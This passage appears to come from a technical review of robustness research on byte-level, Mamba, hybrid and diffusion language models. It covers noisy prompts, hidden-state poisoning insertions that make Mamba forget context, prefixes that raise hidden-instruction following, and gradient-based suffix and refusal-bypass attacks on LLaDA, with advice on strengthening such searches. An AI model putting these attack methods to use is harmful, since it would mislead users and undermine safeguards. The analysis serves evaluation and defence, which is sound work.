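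The test consists of very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, which native speakers translated and then altered by hand. The table shows the relative degradation in per cent for some of the alterations. TokenMonster is an unusual tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned only from English.

| Alteration | ByT5 (bytes) | Llama 3.2 | TokenMonster | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
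| English, neighbouring keys | 19 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| English, typos such as "doctro" | 17 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| English, scanning errors | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| English, deleted characters | 9 | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Turkish, neighbouring keys | 13 | 26 | 15 | 24 |
| Turkish, typos | 11 | 22 | 9 | 17 |
| Chinese, scanning errors | 11 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| All English noise | 14 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| All noise in the other languages | 18 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
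| English in decorative Unicode characters | 53 | 59 | 51 | 53 |

On English typos such as "doctro", the byte model lost about twice as much accuracy as the model with Llama's tokenizer. However, the results for individual kinds of alteration are uncertain because the English part has only 1,180 examples across 42 kinds, or about 28 for each. At that size, a gap of nine points is a difference of two or three questions.

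The totals are more reliable. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version three times from different random starting values, which shows how much its results vary by chance. The three models lost 9%, 9% and 14% on English noise, and the main results list one of them at 15%. A one-point difference between ByT5 and Llama is too small to distinguish from this variation. In the other four languages, the three models lost 24% to 29%, and ByT5's 18% is clearly outside that range. Reading bytes therefore seems to help with noise in those four languages but not noticeably in English. Altıntaş and colleagues think that errors do more harm in languages such as Turkish, where words can have many endings and one error can change all the token boundaries.

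ByT5 may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on less text. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but ByT5's tokens are single bytes, so its training text came to 100 gigabytes, compared with 452 for the Llama version. A check with equal amounts of text gave similar robustness results, but it covered only four subword tokenizers.

Decorative characters, such as letters inside circles, hurt the byte model as much as the others because their bytes are completely different from those of ordinary letters. XGLM, whose tokenizer converts most of these characters to plain letters before splitting the text, lost only 11%.

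TokenMonster had the best (lowest) average over all the alterations, at 17% compared with ByT5's 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it benefits from treating variants such as "hello" with and without a space in front alike, whereas many tokenizers give them separate tokens. However, its accuracy on unaltered text was the lowest of the fourteen, at 76% compared with an average of 84%.

Their overall average supports their conclusion that the tokenizer matters more than the model's size, but their results on noise do not. With Llama's tokenizer, the loss on English noise fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 15% at one billion and 9% at seven billion. The losses across the fourteen tokenizers span about the same range, from 10% to 19%. In the other languages, the largest Llama version lost 14%, less than the smaller byte model.

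Released byte models show no consistent advantage on these questions either. The one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer lost 6% on English noise and 23% on noise in the other languages, compared with 8% and 18% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Bolmo, a byte model made from the token-based OLMo models, lost 23% on English noise at one billion parameters and 11% at seven billion. These models also differ in training data, so the figures can't isolate the effect of reading bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a model that learns where to split text has in effect learned a tokenizer, and may have similar weaknesses.

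### Synonyms, paraphrases and deliberate attacks

Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't break any tokens. "Good" and "fine", for example, are both common words with their own tokens, so a byte model has no damaged word to read more easily. Even a spelling mistake can mislead a model without breaking a token. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "the number of days in a week", 6 of the 14 models got it wrong, even though "weak" has its own token.

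Their questions include two tests of rewording. In English, ByT5 lost 8% when similar words were substituted, and the average model lost 7%. When equivalent expressions were substituted, ByT5 lost 2% and the average model lost 8%. In the other languages, ByT5 was sometimes better than average and sometimes worse. These groups are as small as the others, too small to show whether ByT5 has an advantage. The larger synonym and paraphrase tests on current models, described in the previous section, did not include a byte model.

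These studies of byte models used only noise that was random or written by hand. None tested an attacker who searches for the most harmful change. Replaying old adversarial examples would not test this either, since they transfer poorly to models with a different tokenizer.

An adaptive attacker would also have new targets. Bao and colleagues' student models split text at spaces, so a few well-placed spaces might do more harm than the same number of random typing errors. Against the Byte Latent Transformer, an attacker could search for letters that move the patch boundaries. The search might not take much compute, since each position has only 255 alternative bytes, compared with about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.

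## Mamba and other state-space models

A pure state-space model processes text one token at a time and stores information from it in a state, a set of numbers whose size stays fixed however long the text gets. Long texts therefore take less computation than they do in a Transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. Mamba, a state-space language model from 2023, matched Transformers on some benchmarks. But because a pure state-space model has no attention, it cannot recover information from earlier tokens once its state has lost it.

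### A memory of fixed size

After each token, the model updates its state h by the rule

h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t

where x_t is the vector for the new token, A_t sets how much of the old state remains, and B_t sets how much of the new token goes in. In Mamba, both depend on the token, so the model can learn to store a name and skip a filler word. The factors in A_t lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from growing without limit.

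In Mamba, a single quantity computed from each token controls both how much of the state the token erases and how much it writes, so a token that erases a lot also tends to write a lot. Suppose the state is a single number, 8, that holds something useful from earlier in the text, and each of the next six tokens halves the state and adds 2. The state ends at 4.0625, of which only 8 × 0.5⁶ = 0.125 comes from the earlier text and the rest from the six new tokens. If each token had instead kept 98% of the state and added 0.08, 7.09 of the original 8 would remain.

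In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that an earlier token's influence on a layer's output shrinks exponentially with distance. They also tested small models on images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy by 81%, while noise on the first 32 cut it by only 2%. A Transformer lost 8% from noise at the end and 23% from noise at the start. H3, another state-space model, lost only 13% from noise at the end, so the effect varies a lot among state-space models.

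In text, the bias towards recent tokens may be milder. When Mabrok and Zafari (2025) moved the key information in a prompt from the beginning to the end, its average influence on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba rose by about 11% (*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*). *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) reports that outliers close to the question harm Mamba more than they harm a Transformer, unless Mamba has been trained to handle them.

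Fading can also protect a model. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to Mamba's input do not grow as it processes more text, and supports the proof with tests of rounding errors. A typing error replaces whole tokens, so it is not small in this sense, but its effect on the state should fade along with the rest of that part of the text.

### Short inputs that overwrite the state

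Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether a short text insertion can make Mamba lose information about what came before it. Their theoretical argument generalizes the example above. If every inserted token multiplies the old state by at most ρ, a number below 1, then at most ρ^L of the old state is left after L tokens. The last token's contribution has not shrunk, so a long enough insertion always outweighs the old state.

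The number of tokens needed to suppress old information depends on ρ, the fraction that remains after each token. Reducing the old information to 1% takes seven tokens if ρ is 0.5, but 459 if ρ is 0.99. Ordinary text also has factors below 1, so this argument alone does not show that short inputs are dangerous.

To find out, the researchers built a retrieval test from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers. The model reads one abstract, then the inserted text or nothing, then six unrelated abstracts. It then answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score corrects for guessing:

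score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A model that guesses gets about 0, and a perfect model gets 1. The seven inserted texts were in plain language, and writing them required no access to the models. The last two models in the table also got a reminder before the questions to focus on the first abstract.

| Model | Type | Clean score | Average under the seven inputs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
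| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | State-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, which corresponds to a drop in plain accuracy from 62.1% to 54.5%, or about 18 of the 240 questions. The loss is small but probably real. Across four versions of the prompt, five of the seven inputs caused statistically significant drops of 5.0 to 8.1 points, while the other two lowered accuracy by less than two points.

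Mamba also does not seem to have simply followed an instruction to forget. In a larger set of inputs, the most harmful one lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and a version with the same form but a harmless message still lowered it by 5.4. These figures are less certain because the 7.5 is the largest drop among 108 inputs, and because Mamba's accuracy without any attack was 59.2% in this experiment, compared with 63.8% for the same type of prompt in the main one.

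The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Inputs optimised to overwrite the state in Mamba's first layer mostly did less damage than the plain-language ones. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore looked at later layers and found a correlation of −0.97 between the signal strength in one middle layer and the score. That figure seems to include a scoring error. For one of the seven inputs, an early version of the scoring program cut the first letter off every answer and marked them all wrong. The published table has the corrected score, which is as high as the clean one, although this input produced the strongest signal. Recalculating the correlation from the published numbers gives −0.97 with the mistaken zero and −0.10 with the corrected score. Without that input it is −0.94, so the pattern holds for the other six but not for this one.

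### Whether the architecture is the cause

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b are a matched pair, with the same number of parameters and the same training data. But Pythia answered only 51.7% of the clean questions correctly, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so its score can't show whether the attack makes it forget the abstract. Le Mercier and colleagues report that Pythia's score rose by 41% under attack. Their table implies about 59%, but either figure amounts to only about one percentage point of accuracy.

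They added SmolLM3 because it does not have this problem. It answered almost everything correctly with or without the attack. However, SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions and Mamba was not, so the two differ in more than architecture. A perfect score can also miss damage, since an attack may make a model less confident without changing its answer.

Jamba makes the comparison harder to interpret. Seven eighths of its sequence-mixing layers are Mamba layers, yet it withstood the seven inputs as well as SmolLM3 did. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that its few attention layers recover what the Mamba layers lose. A simpler explanation is also plausible: strong models may withstand these inputs whatever their architecture. The researchers found no open, instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size that could distinguish between these explanations, and they base their claim about architecture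 on the mechanism rather than on this comparison.

### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

Mamba-2 applies one shrinking factor to a whole group of state values, while Mamba can use a different factor for each value. A single token can therefore erase a whole group, but an attack has to affect many groups together. The theoretical argument still applies. In the test, Mamba-2's score was on average slightly higher with the seven inputs than without them. A search aimed at Mamba-2 then found that 37 of 95 inputs reduced its score to zero. Its clean accuracy was only 55.8%, so even falling to random guessing would lower it by only about six points.

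Hybrids, which combine state-space or similar recurrent layers with attention, matter more in practice because several developers now use them in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), for example, describes a design made mostly of Mamba-2 and expert layers, with a few attention layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Six of the seven inputs did not lower its score, and the seventh lowered it from 0.892 to 0.683. Pure Mamba-2 got its best score, 0.267, with that same input. If the input worked by overwriting the state of Mamba-2 layers, it should have harmed the pure model too, so Nemotron's score probably fell for another reason.

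Jamba's score fell from nearly perfect to zero under one automatically optimised input, which contained a special marker that signals the end of a text. The same input also reduced Pythia's score to zero, though that score was already close to zero. Three instruction-tuned Transformers resisted the input, and Nemotron still scored 0.958 when the marker was used alone. A model may have learned to treat whatever comes before such a marker as part of a different document, and it could learn this without a state-space layer. Le Mercier and colleagues also regard this result as a mixed failure, not as clear evidence of overwriting.

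They put more weight on a second experiment, which measured how often models followed instructions hidden in the text they were processing. Adding a prefix similar to the overwriting inputs raised this rate from 49.0% to 74.3% for Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The prefix combined several elements, however, and one of them alone multiplied the rate by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no state-space layers. The experiment shows that Jamba is more likely to follow hidden instructions than these two Transformers, but not that its Mamba layers are the reason.

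*CLASP* (2026), by the same three researchers, presents a detector that examines the outputs of Mamba's layers for signs of an overwriting input. The detector reached an F1 of 99.3% at identifying altered documents and averaged 91.6% on inputs structured differently from its training data. An adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector, would be a harder test.

### Adversarial training of state-space models

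Adversarial training adds inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. An earlier paper, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether this makes state-space models more robust, using small models that read images pixel by pixel. It compared four pure state-space designs, including Mamba, with Mega, which adds attention.

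They concluded that pure state-space models struggle to benefit from adversarial training, but their figures are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mamba's accuracy under a strong combination of attacks was 0.4% after ordinary training and 33.1% after one kind of adversarial training. That training also lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 72.6% to 58.7%.

Whether attention helped depended on the training method. With TRADES, Mega kept 37.5% accuracy under attack, the best of the five, and Mamba kept 29.9%. With the more basic method, Mega kept 25.8%, the worst of the five, and Mamba kept 33.1%. Mega also showed robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on the attacks it trains on while getting worse on new ones. Under a weaker attack, its accuracy peaked at 40.5% and fell to 30.7% by the end of training.

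Qi and colleagues attribute the results to how errors pass through the recurrence. In older designs, where A and B are the same for every input, the model's parameters limit both how large the error can grow and how far training can reduce it. In Mamba, A and B depend on the input, so a changed input also changes how the model updates its state, and the error can grow much larger. Attention rescales the output and can bring the results for altered and clean inputs closer together. A simpler rescaling step gave much of the same benefit without the overfitting. This work is on images and may not carry over to text.

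### Typing errors, synonyms and other small changes

Few researchers have tested state-space language models on ordinary changes to text. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *Prototype Transformer*, which introduces a new architecture and uses others as baselines. They trained a Llama-style Transformer, Mamba and DeltaNet (another recurrent model) from scratch on the same web text with the same tokenizer. Llama and Mamba predicted new text about equally well, with perplexities of 25.8 and 26.5 (lower is better), while DeltaNet did worse at 31.5.

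The researchers then made small changes to sentences and measured how much each model's prediction of the next token shifted. The last three rows of the table show changes that alter the meaning, so the prediction should shift.

| Change | Llama-style | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.626 |
| Spelling variants | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.355 |
| Synonyms | 0.145 | 0.013 | 0.636 |
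| Word forms | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.667 |
| Contractions | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.831 |
| Abbreviations | 0.333 | 0.144 | 1.066 |
| Punctuation | 0.174 | 0.443 | 0.580 |
| Negation | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.173 |
| Gender | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Number | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.282 |

The measure is described as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 1, but one reported value is above 1. The scale must therefore differ from the usual one, so only the comparisons between models are informative.

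Mamba's predictions shifted less than Llama's under every harmless change except punctuation. DeltaNet, which is also recurrent, shifted most under all of them, so recurrence alone does not make a model stable. But Mamba's predictions also barely changed when the meaning did. After a change of negation, its most likely next token stayed the same 99.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for Llama. In Jia and Liang's terms, Mamba may be less oversensitive and more overstable. Fading memory could explain both results, because the test measures only the prediction after the last word, and an earlier change may have lost much of its influence by then. Punctuation might be the exception because a change to the final mark would have had no time to fade.

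These models are tiny by current standards, and a shift in predictions does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, where Llama averaged 71.6 and Mamba 68.6, but did not report GLUE scores on perturbed text.

The tokenizer also affects the robustness of state-space models. *MambaByte* (2024) compares a Mamba model that reads bytes with one that reads tokens. The paper adds noise to alternate 100-word stretches of books and measures how well each model predicts the unaltered stretches in between. The token-based model's predictions worsened more under every kind of noise tested. The noise test did not include a Transformer, so it doesn't show whether Mamba is more or less robust than attention.

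A larger study, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), has the same gap because all 18 language models it tested were Transformers. It measured how the models' predictions changed as words were removed or characters altered. The models followed nearly the same curve when words were removed, varying by 2.0% around the average, compared with 4.8% when characters were altered. Testing a few state-space models would show whether they follow the same curve, and would take fairly little work because the method needs no labelled questions.

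### Better matched pairs

A fair test of architecture needs two models of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. Both should score well above chance on clean text but short of perfect, so that a drop in either model's score can be detected. New attacks should also be generated for each model.

Two existing pairs of models allow a close comparison between hybrids and Transformers. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with only 4 attention layers out of 52, alongside a Transformer trained on exactly the same data. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the resulting hybrid in nearly the same way. When both models were extended to long texts by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9% and the Transformer 70.9% on a retrieval test with 64,000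 tokens. So a few attention layers seem to be enough to prevent serious forgetting on clean text. No published work seems to compare the models in either pair on perturbed text.

The Olmo pair would test a different kind of memory from Mamba's. A Gated DeltaNet layer also shrinks its whole state a little at each token, but it can remove the item that the new token replaces and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Inputs that overwrite Mamba's state may therefore have less effect on a Gated DeltaNet layer. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen 3.5 among the models that use this kind of layer. Typing errors badly hurt Qwen3.5-9B in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but without a matching Transformer for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that loss comes from its architecture.

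## Diffusion language models

Llama, GPT and Mamba write an answer from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The paper listed "enhanced robustness" among the model's advantages, although its main experiments did not use noisy prompts. Later tests with noisy prompts found that LLaDA was more robust, but did not clearly show the same for Dream, a second diffusion model.

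### How masked diffusion works

LLaDA is a Transformer whose attention runs in both directions, like BERT's. In training, a program draws a number t between 0 and 1 for each text and replaces each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability t. The model predicts the hidden tokens, and training reduces the loss

L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ 1[token i is masked] · log p(x_i | x_t) ]

where x_t is the partly masked text, x_i is the original token at position i, and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of masks. BERT learned in a similar way, but with a fixed share of masks. Because t can be close to 1, LLaDA also learns to fill in texts that are almost entirely blank.

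It answers a question as follows:

1. The program places the question in front of a row of masks, one for each token of the answer.
2. The model predicts a token for every mask at once.
3. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probability and turns the rest back into masks.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no masks remain.

With eight masked tokens and four passes, the model predicts all eight tokens in the first pass and keeps two, predicts the other six in the second and keeps two more, and so on. Kept tokens do not change in later passes, as *LLaDA-V* (2025) explains.

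None of the denoising steps changes the prompt, so a misspelling stays in the input on every pass. The noise that the model learns to remove consists of masks, which show exactly where a token is missing, whereas a misspelling is unmarked. Training also gives little reason to expect the model to repair misspellings, since the visible tokens in a training text are always the original ones. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA to follow instructions, they masked only the answers. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) masks prompts in fine-tuning too, but masking a word is different from misspelling it.

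Reading in both directions could also help LLaDA interpret altered words. In "What is the cpaital of France?", it can use "France" when it processes the misspelt word, whereas a left-to-right model can only combine the two at a later position. But BERT also reads in both directions, and TextFooler still fooled it easily.

### Two pairs of models

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They applied five kinds of character noise (such as swaps, wrong keys and look-alike letters from other alphabets) at four rates each, and four kinds of word noise (including deletions and synonyms) at three rates each, for a total of 32 conditions. The tasks were GSM8K (maths problems), TriviaQA (trivia) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), with 200 questions per condition. The table shows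 percentages averaged over the 32 conditions. Relative degradation is again the share of clean accuracy lost.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 62.5 | 43.4 | 30.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 46.0 | 24.5 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | Dream-7B | 19.0 | 12.1 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5 | 56.8 | 31.5 |
| TriviaQA | LLaDA-8B | 18.5 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
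| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 54.5 | 32.3 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA | Dream-7B | 22.0 | 14.4 | 34.5 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA-8B | 86.0 | 64.3 | 25.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3-8B | 84.0 | 54.2 | 35.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Dream-7B | 81.5 | 64.9 | 20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0 | 72.0 | 20.0 |

Diffusion was associated with greater robustness in the first pair of models but not in the second. LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama on all three tasks, and in 88% to 91% of the noise conditions on each. These differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared the same two models 32 times, so they cannot show how another diffusion model would behave. In the second pair, Dream had no advantage over Qwen2.5 on any task.

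LLaDA's lead over Llama 3 could be explained by several differences besides the order in which they generate text. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Only Llama 3 went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Their tokenizers may also differ. Yadav and colleagues say LLaDA uses Llama 3's tokenizer, but Nie and colleagues report adapting one to their own data.

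Dream and Qwen2.5 are a closer match. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5's weights and trained them further as a diffusion model on 580 billion tokens. Dream did not lose less than Qwen2.5, which refutes the claim that diffusion always improves robustness. Diffusion may still help in some cases, because Dream may have inherited Qwen2.5's way of processing misspellings. If it did, this pair would understate the effect of training a diffusion model from scratch.

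### A problem with Dream's maths score

Dream's clean score of 19.0% on GSM8K is almost certainly too low for a properly configured model. Ye and colleagues report 81.0%, and *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports 83.0%. Some gap is normal when two teams use different prompts, but Dream's is far larger than those of LLaDA and Llama 3, which also scored well below the 78% that Nie and colleagues measured for each.

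Yadav and colleagues' own figures contradict the score too. They report that Dream's mean confidence on the clean questions was 98.3% and its calibration error was 18.3 points. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and it cannot be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. Dream must therefore have answered at least 80% of the questions correctly in the run that produced those figures.

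The likely cause is a default setting that fills the blanks in random order. Yadav and colleagues warn that this setting cuts Dream's scores on long answers by a factor of three to four. They say they used the recommended setting instead, but an appendix mentions a later run with a "corrected sampler", so some earlier results may not have used the recommended setting.

On GSM8K, the difference in favour of Qwen2.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it should not count as evidence because it depends on Dream's doubtful clean score. The best evidence against a general diffusion advantage comes from ARC-Challenge, where Dream's clean score is plausible and the two models lost 20.4% and 20.0%.

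A smaller test by Yadav and colleagues makes even that less certain. It added noise only to the question, whereas the main experiment added noise to the whole prompt, including the instructions on how to format the answer. Dream lost less than Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (38.3% against 46.0%) and TriviaQA (22.2% against 33.3%), and the two were equal on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, LLaDA lost 48.8% and Llama 3 lost 52.7%, a smaller gap than in the main experiment. Part of LLaDA's lead there may have come from coping better with damaged instructions. But the smaller test used only three kinds of noise, with 50 questions per task for the Dream pair, so its differences could come down to two or three answers.

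LLaDA's advantage over Llama 3 on GSM8K also depended on the kind of noise. It was large for wrong-key typos and look-alike letters and small for synonyms. Yadav and colleagues write that look-alike letters were the most harmful character noise for diffusion models, but in their table this noise harmed LLaDA least.

A smaller pair of models allows a better comparison. Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model with one billion parameters each, using the same architecture and data. No published work seems to have tested that pair on noisy prompts. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compares a pair matched in size and training, but it adds noise to the models' weights rather than to the text.

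### High confidence in wrong answers

Software can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. Yadav and colleagues define confidence in an n-token answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n). On clean questions, LLaDA's average confidence ranged from 97.6% to 100%, depending on the task, and Llama 3's from 76.8% to 83.7%. Even at the highest noise rate, the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 93% or more while their accuracy fell sharply.

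The same three researchers studied this more closely in *Unsure but Certain* (2026). On GSM8K questions with swapped characters, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. The high confidence is partly a result of the method, because the program keeps a token when it is more probable than the other candidates.

Rescaling all the confidence scores can bring average confidence closer to the real accuracy. For LLaDA, it reduced the calibration error under noise from 61.0 to 13.3 points. But rescaling leaves the answers in the same order, and a filter depends on that order. AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence ranks answers, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

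| Model | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy | Errors with over 95% confidence, clean (%) | Errors with over 95% confidence, noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.664 | 0.575 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dream-7B | 0.565 | 0.540 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.4 | 8.9 |

With an AUROC of 0.575, filtering LLaDA's answers by confidence is nearly useless. If LLaDA answered only the half of the noisy questions it was most confident about, 57.5% of its answers would still be wrong, compared with 62.8% if it answered all of them. Generating each answer twice and checking whether the two agree works better, with an AUROC of 0.711, but doubles the computation.

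The figures in *Unsure but Certain* don't support its conclusion that noise does more damage to how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones in diffusion models. Llama 3's AUROC fell by 0.113 and LLaDA's by 0.089. The diffusion models' average AUROC was already 0.068 lower on clean text, and the gap was slightly smaller under noise, at 0.063. Dream's confidence also changed more under noise than LLaDA's, and the share of Dream's errors with over 95% confidence fell from 77.8% to 18.0%.

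### Detecting an error without correcting it

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal vectors contain information about the noise. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a token's vector whether the token is corrupted. At the best layer, the probes were over 93% accurate for all four models. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the models encode the corruption well enough but fail later, while generating the answer.

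The probes are correlational, so they can't show this: a model may contain information that has no effect on its answers. Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. In "What is the of France?", one of the paper's examples of a deleted word, it is obvious that something is missing but not that the word was "capital". A probe might also do well just by detecting the unusual tokens that misspellings produce.

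They also masked suspicious tokens in the prompt and let the diffusion model fill them in before answering. None of the five versions of this step reliably helped. On GSM8K with wrong-key typos, LLaDA scored 49.5% without the step, 50.0% with the best version and 42.5% with one that used a spell-checker. They took the failure as further support for their explanation. But the spell-checker also flagged correct names and mathematical variables, and a repair that damages correct words would fail no matter what caused the original errors.

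LLaDA can sometimes repair a noisy prompt when asked to. *Unsure but Certain* took noisy questions that LLaDA had answered wrongly and had the model rewrite them cleanly. The rewritten questions contained 73.8% of the original numbers, and LLaDA then answered 23.3% of these questions correctly. Llama 3 did about as well on its own confident errors, with 68.7% and 22.6%. An extra rewriting step might therefore correct some errors, but diffusion doesn't seem to make a model better at rewriting.

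The same paper reports one causal test, which shifted LLaDA's internal state in a direction associated with correct answers. The shift slightly changed the probability the model assigned to its own answer but did not improve its accuracy. Because the direction tracked correctness rather than corruption, the result does not settle where noise causes errors.

### A search that could not follow its gradient

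Besides adding random noise, Yadav and colleagues ran a white-box search for short prompt suffixes that make a model answer TriviaQA questions wrongly. The most effective suffixes lowered accuracy by 44 points for Llama 3 and 25 for Qwen2.5. Of the diffusion models, Dream lost only 5 points and LLaDA gained 2. Yadav and colleagues conclude that diffusion models naturally resist this kind of attack, though they limit the claim to short suffixes and small searches.

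The choice of task makes this result hard to interpret. LLaDA answered only 18.5% of the clean TriviaQA questions correctly, and Dream 22.0%. An attack counted as successful if accuracy dropped by at least 20%. If that means percentage points, as the figures suggest, LLaDA could not have met the threshold even by getting every question wrong. ARC-Challenge, where both models score above 80%, would have been a better choice.

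The search was also short, with 50 steps and suffixes of four to eight tokens. That was enough to work on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but the loss is a much better guide for attacking these left-to-right models, because one pass gives its exact value for a known answer. A diffusion model's loss is an average over many possible sets of masks, and the search used a single random set at each step.

Such an estimate is right on average but can be far off on any one step. Suppose a change would raise the loss by 1, and a single estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. One estimate has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 400 estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, and the average has the right sign 98% of the time.

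The recorded losses fit this explanation. They rose steadily for the left-to-right models and fluctuated for the diffusion models, whose gradients were large but kept changing direction. The randomness was in the attacker's estimate, although Yadav and colleagues regard the instability as a protective property of diffusion models. They ran LLaDA without random sampling, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, and a harmful suffix would remain harmful however hard it was to find.

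### Gradient masking

Researchers who work on image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. It occurs when the gradients of a model or defence stop being useful to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that this can happen unintentionally and that the model often remains vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients.

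*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the best-known case study, examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of the seven used randomness, which made the gradient from a single random draw misleading, so the attackers averaged gradients over many draws. They ran each search until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

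Diffusion models have also been used to defend image classifiers. DiffPure uses one to clean an image before it is classified. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) warns that the randomness and repeated passes in such defences obscure the gradients. DiffPure's originally reported accuracy under attack on small photographs was 71.29%. A better evaluation reduced this to 51.13%, and the stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83%. The defence had not changed, so about a third of its apparent robustness came from weak testing.

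*Obfuscated Gradients* lists several warning signs, including random changes that find errors a gradient search misses. Something similar happened with LLaDA. Random noise lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 18.5% to 12.8% on average, while the optimised suffixes did not lower it at all. The comparison is loose, because the noise damaged the question and the suffixes left it intact, but it is a good reason to distrust the search. A stronger test would average many gradient estimates per step, search for longer and include random suffixes as a control.

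### Other attacks on diffusion models

In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) separately tried the same family of attacks on LLaDA, in an exploratory test of refusals with 50 prompts. The suffix attacks again largely failed, even with 20 tokens. Another variant succeeded substantially more often, so LLaDA does not resist gradient-guided attacks in general. The loss was again erratic and a poor guide to success. In one set of ten attempts, the only successful one had the third-worst loss.

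Neyroud and Corley could calculate the loss from up to 128 random sets of masks, and using fewer did not make it more erratic. Noisy estimates may therefore not fully explain why the search is difficult. The loss itself perhaps measures the wrong thing, and averaging alone might not fix the search. They mostly used the version of LLaDA without instruction training, and they had little computing power and expected that more would raise the success rates.

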